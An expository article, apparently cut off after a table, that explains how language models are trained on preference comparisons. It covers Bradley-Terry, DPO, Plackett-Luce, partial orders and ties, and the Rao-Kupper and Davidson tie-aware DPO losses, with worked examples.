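# Training language models on partial orders and ties: pairwise, listwise and graph-based preference objectives

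## How is a language model trained on comparisons?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements of which response to a prompt is better. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. A pretrained model can reliably do little other than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

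Developers could train a model only on written examples of the answers they want. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Most people can say which of two summaries is better, even if they couldn't write a good one.

These judgements rarely form a complete ranking without ties. Two answers to an arithmetic problem may both be right, and some pairs of summaries may never have been compared. A training objective, the formula that training minimises, has to handle these ties and missing comparisons. Pairwise objectives add up a loss over comparisons of two responses. Listwise objectives compute one loss on a whole ranked list, and graph-based objectives use a directed graph whose edges run from better responses to worse ones. Most of these objectives are based on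 two old probability models, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, and on an algebraic result from 2023.

### The policy and the reward model

Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Since the model produces a response token by token, this probability is the product of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before preference training, and developers use it to measure how much the policy has changed.

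A *reward model* is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the *score*. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into the score.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a policy, a reference model and a reward model. Its best-known instance is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods were reused for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring each of the policy's responses. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all of its pairs, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and a reward model overfits if they are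 scattered through the dataset, so OpenAI kept each prompt's pairs in one batch and averaged their loss.

### Kinds of order

In a *total order*, every pair of responses has a winner. For example, a labeller who ranks five summaries from best to worst without ties produces a total order.

A *weak order* is a ranking with ties, where a *tie* is a positive judgement that two responses are equally good. For example, marking twenty answers to an arithmetic problem right or wrong sorts them into two classes. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and answers within a class tie.

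A *partial order* is looser because some pairs may have no winner. It is transitive, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Suppose one program beats another when it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If program P passes tests 1, 2 and 3, Q passes 1 and 2, and R passes 3 and 4, then P beats Q. R is *incomparable* with both because it passes test 4, which they fail, and fails tests 1 and 2, which they pass.

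Incomparability differs from a tie because it does not imply that two programs are equally good. If P tied with R, and R with Q, then P and Q would also have to tie. Here P is incomparable with R, and R with Q, yet P beats Q. Ranked classes therefore cannot represent these three programs without adding or losing a preference. Placing R level with P implies that R beats Q, and placing it level with Q implies that R loses to P, but the tests support neither result. The literature does not always distinguish incomparability from ties. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its preference data as a partial order but stores it as ranked classes, which form a weak order, and puts incomparable responses in the same class as tied ones. Two programs with the same pass rate share a class even if they pass different tests, so P would come first, with Q and R level behind it.

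Four responses to one prompt, a, b, c and d, are enough to compare the objectives by hand. The judges preferred a to both b and c, rated b and c equal, and preferred both to d. They don't need to compare a with d, because a's place above d follows by transitivity. The data is a weak order with a at the top, b and c in the middle and d at the bottom. If the judges had not compared b with c, the recorded wins would be the same, but b and c would be incomparable rather than equal.

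Suppose also that the four responses have *strengths* of 4, 2, 2 and 1. A response's strength is the exponential of its score, so the scores are ln 4 ≈ 1.386 for a, ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for b and c, and ln 1 = 0 for d.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns strengths into chances. The probability that one response beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

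The second form comes from dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_1}$. In the example, a beats b with probability 4/(4+2) = 2/3, and a beats d with probability 4/5. The probability depends only on the *margin*, the difference between the two scores. Multiplying all four strengths by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine how good a response is in absolute terms.

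To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. In practice they minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, which for one comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is the log loss

$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

At the example's strengths, the loss is 0.405 for a judgement that a beats b and 1.099 for the opposite judgement. Under the model, each label is a noisy draw, so both judgements are possible. Judges who follow these strengths will pick b over a one time in three, and over many such judgements the average loss is lowest at the example's margin of 0.693. But preference datasets often hold only a single judgement for a pair. If that judgement favours a, the loss on the pair keeps falling however large the margin grows.

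In the model, b beats c with probability 1/2 and c beats b with probability 1/2. These sum to 1, so the model assigns zero probability to a tie, which was the judges' verdict.

### From the reward model to DPO

With a reward model in hand, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

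The first term is the average reward $r$ of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the KL divergence. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$; it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

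Sampling responses and nudging the policy towards high reward is slow and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, removes the need for it by solving the problem on paper. Both terms are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they merge into one. Dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi} \left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) \right)$$

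Now define a new distribution by taking the reference policy, multiplying the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by whatever constant makes the total equal one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is the *partition function*. For each prompt, substituting $\pi^*$ into the minimisation leaves the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

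As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. The way out is to run the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, and in the difference the term disappears. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can report. Put the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, define its score as $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the DPO loss is the log loss from before:

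$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The cancellation needs a shared prompt. Responses to two different prompts have different partition functions, and DPO cannot compare them.

Suppose that in the running example a, b, c and d are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/4, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $Z$ is (4+2+2+1)/4 = 2.25, and the optimal policy gives the four responses probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The DPO score of a is $\log\frac{4/9}{1/4}$ = 0.575 and that of b is −0.118. Each is $\log 2.25$ = 0.811 below the original score, so the margin between them is still 0.693. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the policy on a, which gets 64 per cent of the probability at $\beta$ = 0.5 and 99.8 per cent at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

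Rafailov and colleagues prove that this rewriting does not restrict what the model can learn, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. Any reward function can be put in the DPO form by subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the formula for the reward comes from the KL-regularised objective alone. Bradley-Terry enters only in the last step, so another preference model can replace it, provided that it too depends only on differences in reward.

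Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)$. At the example's strengths, the factor $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ for the pair a and b is 1/3. A policy that scored the two in the wrong order by the same margin would get 2/3, and so a larger correction. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser to raise winners and lower losers without this weight, its output became the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

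In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. However, Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in several later controlled comparisons, and that DPO often lowers the probability of the winner along with that of the loser, since the loss depends only on the margin. Developers have kept using DPO because it is simple and takes little compute. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B were all trained with DPO or a variant of it.

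### The Plackett-Luce model

For longer lists there is a natural extension of Bradley-Terry. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top. It picks the best response with probability proportional to strength, removes it, picks the best of the rest in the same way, and goes on until none remain. For $K$ responses numbered in ranked order,

$$P(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

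Take the order a, b, c, d. The model picks a from all four with probability 4/9, then b from the remaining three with probability 2/5, then c over d with probability 2/3, and d is left over. The product is

$$\frac{4}{9} \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.119,$$

a loss of 2.13. The order a, c, b, d has the same probability, as b and c are equally strong, and no other order of the four does better. The reverse order, d, c, b, a, comes out at 0.009.

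With two responses, the product's first factor is $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$ and its second is one, which gives Bradley-Terry. The two models also agree on pairs within longer lists. Whenever a and b both remain, the odds of picking a over b are 4 to 2 whatever else is on the list, and across all 24 orders a ranks ahead of b with probability 2/3. Economists and psychologists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. It is a substantive assumption about judges, who may well compare two responses differently when they also see a third.

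The DPO algebra carries over without change. Replace each reward by its log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, and every exponential in the product, above and below the line, picks up the same factor $Z(x)^\beta$. It cancels at each stage. The result is a listwise DPO loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_\theta(x,y_j)}},$$

which Rafailov and colleagues derived in an appendix to the original paper. Lambert describes it as far less used in practice than the pairwise form, though the developers of Starling, an early open family of RLHF models, trained their reward models with a Plackett-Luce loss.

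### Tractability, transitivity, fidelity

Objectives for ties and partial orders differ in what they cost, and three criteria separate them.

A loss is *tractable* if it can be computed in practice. DPO on one pair needs four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of two models. Plackett-Luce on a ranking of $K$ responses needs two log-probabilities per response and some additions. A loss that refers to every possible ranking is hard to compute directly, because $K$ responses have $K!$ total orders, which is 24 for four responses and 362,880 for nine. Sometimes the structure of the model makes the calculation manageable. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, needed the ranking with the highest Plackett-Luce loss among all $K!$, and proved that sorting the responses from lowest score to highest finds it.

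A model that gives each response one score assumes that the judges' preferences are *transitive*, so it cannot represent a cycle in which a tends to beat b, b tends to beat d and d tends to beat a. Bradley-Terry also fixes the size of every preference from the others. If a beats b at odds of 2 to 1 and b beats d at 2 to 1, then a must beat d at 4 to 1, even if nobody has compared them. When pairwise DPO splits a ranking into pairs, the data lose their transitivity because the loss treats the pairs as unrelated comparisons. The fitted scores still put the responses in a transitive order, so the objection by Liu and colleagues that splitting the ranking "discards transitivity" is true only of the data.

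A loss has *fidelity* if it uses everything the judges reported and nothing else. Dropping the tie between b and c from the dataset violates this, as does treating two responses as equal when nobody compared them. A strict ranking can also conceal near-ties, as Wu and colleagues note, and the loss then treats an accident of the labelling as a preference. For example, if the Plackett-Luce loss is given the order a, b, c, d when the strengths are 4, 2, 2 and 1, the next training step raises the score of b and lowers the score of c, even though the judges called them equal.

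## Why do preference judgements form partial orders with ties?

When a dataset names no winner for two responses, the judge may have found them equal or missed a real difference, each response may be better in some respect, or nobody may have compared them. The first two cases are evidence that the two scores are close. Responses with different strengths may have scores that are far apart, and a missing comparison is no evidence about the scores. Most datasets do not record which of these happened.

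### Four reasons for a missing winner

Some responses are equally good. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training with ties, gives an example from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. Two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois's profession both say that she was a ballet dancer and choreographer and founded the Royal Ballet in London, and GPT-4 gave each a score of 8.5. The version of UltraFeedback that developers commonly use for DPO nevertheless labels one answer the winner and the other the loser.

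A judge may also miss a difference that exists. Chen and colleagues trace this idea to the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who argued in 1967 that judges have a "threshold of sensory perception" and declare a tie when the difference falls below it. On this view, a tie means that the margin is below the threshold, but not necessarily zero. In the running example, b and c both have a strength of 2. If c's strength were 2.1, the margin would be 0.049, and the judges would probably still call the two equal.

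Two responses can also be incomparable because they have different strengths. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,000 comparisons described in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A response that fully answers a dangerous question can win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness. If a response must do at least as well on every attribute to win, as the programs P, Q and R had to on every test, the two are incomparable, however far apart they are on each attribute. The more attributes there are, the less often either response wins overall. If attributes were unrelated and never tied, one of the two responses would win on every attribute half the time with two attributes, but only one time in sixteen with five. Real attributes are correlated, so the true shares are higher.

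A single overall score hides this kind of incomparability. The quality score in UltraFeedback is a weighted combination of helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well the response states its confidence. With equal weights and the other two scores the same, a response that gets 9 for helpfulness and 7 for truthfulness ties with one that gets 7 and 9, even though a judge who cares mainly about truthfulness would prefer the second.

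Finally, many pairs have no winner because comparisons take time and money. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, each vote covers only two responses. Pooling the votes by model still leaves large gaps. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs of models had at least 50 votes with a winner. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's developers concentrated votes on models of similar performance, where the result was less certain, so a missing comparison there reflects the sampling rule more than anything about the answers.

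A few comparisons provide little evidence about a preference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of judgements needed to detect a preference nine times out of ten with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The number is about $2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the true win rate and one half. In the running example, a beats b two times in three, so $\delta$ is 1/6 and the rule gives 95 judgements. An even split among four judges is therefore very weak evidence that a and b are equal.

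### How common are ties?

In chat arenas, about a third of votes have no winner. Tang, Zhang and colleagues found this in three datasets covering text chat, search and images (*Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, 2025). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) gives more recent figures and counts "both are bad" votes separately from ties.

| Data | Judge | Share without a winner | Source |
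|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 383,000 pairs | GPT-4 | 17.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, binarized subset | GPT-4 | 12.1% | Guo and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | users | 29.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Text, search and vision arenas | users | 30–40% | Tang and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023–24, unrelated models | users | 35% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023–24, versions of one model | users | 44% | Bakshi and colleagues |
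| Arena votes, 2026 paper | users | 18.7% ties, 17.0% "both are bad" | *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* |

The figures for GPT-4 and for human voters measure different things. In UltraFeedback, a tie means that two weighted scores are equal, so a finer scale would produce fewer ties from the same opinions. A human voter can press the tie button for any reason.

LMArena (2025), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, released a dataset from its 2025 votes with four outcomes: a win for either model, a tie, or "both are bad". A voter who chooses "both are bad" says that neither answer was good enough, but not whether one was worse. Developers who merge these votes with ties therefore treat the two answers as equal when the voter did not say they were. In the 2026 figures, "both are bad" votes are nearly half of all votes without a winner.

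Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference, though ties were slightly rarer when it was very large. Lee, by contrast, found that ties are concentrated among pairs of models with nearly even win rates. Bakshi and colleagues found that answers with similar wording tie more often, and that related models tie more often than unrelated ones even when their scores are about equally close.

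Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish how similar two models are in ability from how similar two responses are in quality. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one model gave the height of Mount Everest in a single sentence, another gave it in a paragraph about the mountain's history, and a user saw no obvious difference. This tie is poor evidence that the models are equally able, because a strong model and a weak one may both know the height. But preference training compares responses to one prompt, and the tie is evidence that these two responses should have similar scores.

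### What agreement between judges can show

Judges often disagree about close pairs, and we can calculate how often from the Bradley-Terry model. If two judges both follow the running example's strengths, they both pick a over b with probability 4/9 and both pick b over a with probability 1/9, so they agree with probability 5/9, or about 56 per cent. They agree about a and d 68 per cent of the time, and about b and c half the time if they have to choose.

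*TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports agreement among annotators who could choose "Tie". Agreement between human annotators approached 80 per cent on 300 samples, while language models agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. The models may agree more because they share the same preferences, so the result does not show that they distinguish finer differences than people do.

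We also can't tell from agreement rates why judges disagree. If they split about evenly between two responses, they may all be guessing because the difference is too small to see, or they may all be sure of their choice but value different things. Only the first case is evidence that the responses are close in quality. A dataset that keeps only the majority verdict records a winner in both cases.

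Some developers ask for the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) chose among six verdicts, from "much better" through "better" to "slightly better" for either response. The scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees no difference has to pick a side, and a "slightly better" label may reflect either a weak preference or an arbitrary choice. The developers collected three to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most. This rule removes careless labels, but when five annotators split three to two over which response is slightly better, it keeps only the three who agree and discards the evidence that the pair was close.

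### Ties from automatic verifiers

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the judge with a program called a verifier. It may check an answer against the known solution and return pass or fail, or run the submitted code on a set of tests and return the share it passes. Verifiers use few resources and are consistent, but they produce very large groups of tied responses.

The twenty answers to an arithmetic problem from the previous section make 190 pairs. If $k$ of the answers are right, only the $k(20-k)$ pairs that join a right answer to a wrong one have a winner. That number is highest at ten right answers, with 100 winners and 90 ties. With eighteen right answers, there are 36 winners and 154 ties (81 per cent of the pairs). The easiest and hardest problems therefore contribute least to a loss that uses only pairs with a winner, and a problem whose answers are all right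 or all wrong contributes nothing.

A pass rate makes finer distinctions. Ten tests allow eleven possible rates, and so up to eleven classes. But there are 1,024 combinations of passed and failed tests, and two programs with the same rate may fail on entirely different inputs. Such pairs are incomparable if we instead compare the sets of tests each program passes, as with P, Q and R earlier. Both orders also depend on which tests are used. Like a judge with a perception threshold, the verifier ties two programs that pass every test, even if one is much slower or harder to read, though adding a test can break the tie.

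### When missing winners do not form classes

Ties in a weak order are transitive, but judges who cannot see small differences break this rule. Suppose a judge can see a margin only if it is larger than 0.8. In the running example, the judge sees no difference between a and b or between b and d, since both margins are 0.693. But a is 1.386 above d, so the judge prefers a to d.

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, studied orders of this kind in 1956 and named them *semiorders*. In a semiorder, one item beats another exactly when its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Luce illustrated this with a long row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. A person who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups can still tell the first from the last.

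This matters for training because an objective may treat a tie as meaning that two scores should be equal. The judge's two ties would then imply that a, b and d all have the same score, which contradicts the judge's preference for a over d. If a tie means only that the margin is below a threshold, all three verdicts are consistent. Some probability models that allow for ties include such a threshold.

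A missing comparison can have the same effect. If judges preferred a to b and never looked at c, then c is incomparable with both in the record, as with the programs P, Q and R. Ordered classes cannot represent this without adding or losing a preference.

There are 19 partial orders on three named responses. Of these, 13 can be written as ordered classes. In each of the other six, one response is preferred to another and the third is not ranked against either. With four responses, ordered classes cover 75 of the 219 partial orders, and with five, 541 of 4,231.

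Semiorders cover more partial orders because they allow for a threshold. All 19 partial orders on three responses are semiorders, as are 183 of the 219 on four. The other 36 each have one of two shapes, and both shapes help explain why winners are missing.

In one shape, three responses form a chain and the fourth is incomparable with all of them. Each step down the chain is larger than the threshold, so the top and bottom scores are more than two thresholds apart, and no fourth score can be within one threshold of both. In the other shape, there are two pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and no order between the pairs. The winner that scores at least as high as the other should also beat the other's loser, because the other winner is already more than a threshold above that loser. This contradicts the lack of order between the pairs.

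If either shape appears in the data, one fixed threshold cannot explain every pair without a winner. Either some responses are better in different respects, or some pairs were never compared. Tests of programs easily produce the chain. Three programs might pass test 1, tests 1 and 2, and tests 1, 2 and 3 respectively, while a fourth passes only test 4. Human judges are less consistent than tests, so a few such cases among their votes may be noise.

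### Why developers discard ties

Developers have usually discarded tied pairs. Chen and colleagues recount that in 2024 the developers of Meta's Llama 3 trained with DPO only on pairs where the annotator had rated the winner "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar responses. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 sampled several responses to a prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. HelpSteer3-Preference avoids ties during annotation because it does not let annotators mark a tie. Its developers also removed every sample for which an annotator had marked both responses as invalid.

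Each of these policies can also discard clear preferences. The running example has six pairs, one of them a tie. Picking the best and the worst leaves only the preference for a over d. Keeping only large margins, with a cut-off of 1, has the same result because the other four preferences have margins of 0.693.

There is a good reason to do this when the loss can't represent ties. In the running example, the factor $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ in DPO's corrections is 1/3 for a over b, 1/5 for a over d, and 1/2 if someone labels b the winner over c. The largest correction therefore goes to b and c, the pair whose label contains no information. Over many judgements of this pair, the labels would favour b and c equally often and the corrections would cancel out, but they can't cancel in a dataset with only one label per pair.

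Chen and colleagues tested how training on tied pairs affects translation and summarisation. For the main translation experiment, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the higher scorer was labelled the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries, where each pair already had a human label, they trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied. In every task, the best system was trained on clear pairs alone. Adding the tied pairs to the same clear pairs lowered performance at almost every distance from the reference policy, so a shortage of clear examples cannot explain the loss.

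Guo and colleagues found less one-sided results. They trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and measured how often it ranked 1,500 clear pairs correctly. Accuracy was 76.4 per cent with no ties in the training data and 75.0 per cent when ties made up a fifth of it. The difference is 21 pairs, small enough to be mostly chance. The ties also replaced clear pairs, leaving the model fewer of those to learn from. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the average score rose from 66.2 with no ties to 70.8 with a fifth, then fell to 65.6 with three tenths. Swings this large make it hard to tell what effect the ties had.

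Leaderboards provide some further support for discarding ties. Tang and colleagues found that four rating systems predicted the outcomes of later votes slightly better, by 0.5 to 3 per cent on average, when they ignored ties when updating ratings. But each rating covers a model's answers to all prompts, and a tie on an easy question is much better evidence about the two answers than about the two models.

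The case for discarding ties is therefore strongest for DPO in its original form, which requires a winner in every pair. It is weaker as a general rule, because ties are informative even if the original DPO loss cannot use them. Suppose that 40 of 100 judges prefer a, 20 prefer b and 40 see no difference. Discarding the ties leaves a record in which two thirds of the judges prefer a and one third prefer b, and removes the evidence that many found the two responses close. It also shifts the training data towards difficult questions and matters of taste, because ties are most common on easy and objective prompts.

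## How can a pairwise objective learn from a tie?

Developers can add tied pairs to ordinary DPO by labelling one response the winner anyway. When Chen and colleagues did this in translation and summarisation, task performance fell, but the policy also stayed closer to the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence. Several newer objectives give ties their own term in the loss, to keep the policy close to the reference without the drop in performance.

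### Why ties hold the policy near the reference

Suppose many judges compare two responses and split evenly. The average DPO loss over their votes is lowest when the model gives each response a one-half chance of winning, which means a margin of zero. A DPO score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, so a zero margin implies

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

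The two tied responses keep the relative probability they had before training, so they don't have to become equally likely. If the reference policy gives b a probability of 0.3 and c a probability of 0.1, a policy that fits the tie still favours b by 3 to 1.

In Chen and colleagues' data, each tied pair had only one label, so the loss on any single pair still fell as its margin grew. But the labels reflected tiny differences in an automatic quality score, which gave the model little to learn. Margins on the tied pairs barely grew during training, and margins on the clear pairs grew much less than they did without the ties. The weights on DPO's corrections also stayed high, whereas they levelled off after about 500 batches when the model trained on clear pairs alone.

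Training on clear pairs alone causes a different problem, overconfidence about ties. On held-out translations, a DPO model that had never seen a tie gave tied pairs an average margin of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2 (at $\beta$ = 0.1). A margin of 13.2 is a preference probability of 0.999998. The model was nearly certain about most of the tied pairs, but the average was small because it sometimes favoured one translation and sometimes the other, so the margins largely cancelled out.

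### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper's model adds random error to the perception threshold described earlier. The judge names a winner only if the perceived margin, $m = s_1 - s_2$ plus the error, is larger than the threshold $\alpha$. If the error follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability is the function $\sigma$, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(m-\alpha)$. Writing $\lambda$ for strength and $\nu = e^\alpha$, this becomes

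$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1+\nu\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\nu\lambda_1)}.$$

The tie probability is one minus the sum of the two win probabilities. When $\nu$ = 1, the threshold is zero, so ties have zero probability and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

With $\nu$ = 3, the value Chen and colleagues use, two equally strong responses tie half the time. In the running example, a beats b with probability 4/(4+6) = 0.400, b beats a with probability 2/(2+12) = 0.143, and they tie with probability 0.457. One tie is therefore weak evidence that two responses are equally strong, since a tie is nearly as likely between a and b, whose strengths differ by a factor of two, as between b and c, whose strengths are equal.

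The threshold also changes the odds between the two possible winners. When this judge names a winner, the odds are 2.8 to 1 in favor of *a*, compared with 2 to 1 under Bradley-Terry, because a judge who names a winner only when the difference is visible is right more often.

This model has several names. Guo and colleagues call it the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry model and write the threshold as $\alpha$. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) call it Bradley-Terry with ties and use it to train reward models in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*.

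### Davidson's geometric mean

Roger Davidson, a statistician, proposed a different extension in 1970. He kept the odds between the two winners at $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$, as in Bradley-Terry, and made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). Those two requirements, and the fact that the three probabilities must sum to one, fix the model:

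$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}.$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are, though on a different scale from Rao and Kupper's parameter. Equal responses tie half the time when $\nu = 1$, which is equivalent to setting Rao and Kupper's parameter to 3. With $\nu = 1$, a beats b with probability 0.343, b beats a with probability 0.172, and they tie with probability 0.485.

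At $\nu$ = 1 the denominator is the perfect square $(\sqrt{\lambda_1}+\sqrt{\lambda_2})^2$, so the model can be read as two judges each making a Bradley-Terry choice using the square roots of the strengths. If they agree, their choice wins, and if they disagree, the result is a tie. Davidson's model therefore needs no perceptual threshold and suits a dataset in which ties come from divided opinion.

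### Two losses and their gradients

Both models depend only on differences in score, so the intractable term $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley-Terry with each model in turn and called the resulting objectives DPO-RK and DPO-D. Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred response wins or, if the pair is tied, of the probability of a tie.

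The tie terms are easier to understand after a little algebra. In the Rao-Kupper model the tie probability equals $(\nu^2-1)$ times the product of the two win probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, so apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{tie}}_{\text{RK}} = -\log \sigma(m-\alpha) - \log \sigma(-m-\alpha).$$

This is the loss for "$y_1$ won" plus the loss for "$y_2$ won", so a tie counts as a full win for each response. Davidson's tie loss is similar, but the square root halves each logarithm, so a tie counts as half a win for each.

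The derivatives of the tie losses with respect to the margin give the strength of the pull towards zero:

$$\text{DPO-RK: } \sigma(\alpha+m)-\sigma(\alpha-m), \qquad \text{DPO-D: } \frac{e^{m/2}-e^{-m/2}}{2\,(e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+2\nu)}.$$

Each is zero at $m = 0$, positive when $y_1$ is ahead and negative when $y_2$ is ahead. A training step multiplies this number by $\beta$, lowers the log-probability of the response that is ahead and raises that of the other.

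Suppose the judges in the running example call a and b a tie, although their strengths are 4 and 2 and the margin is 0.693. The table also includes the rule that keeps Bradley-Terry and counts a tie as half a win for each response.

| Treatment of the tie | Pull towards zero at margin 0.693 | Pull at a very large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, $\nu$ = 3 | 0.257 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry, half a win each | 0.167 | 0.5 |
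| Davidson, $\nu$ = 1 | 0.086 | 0.5 |

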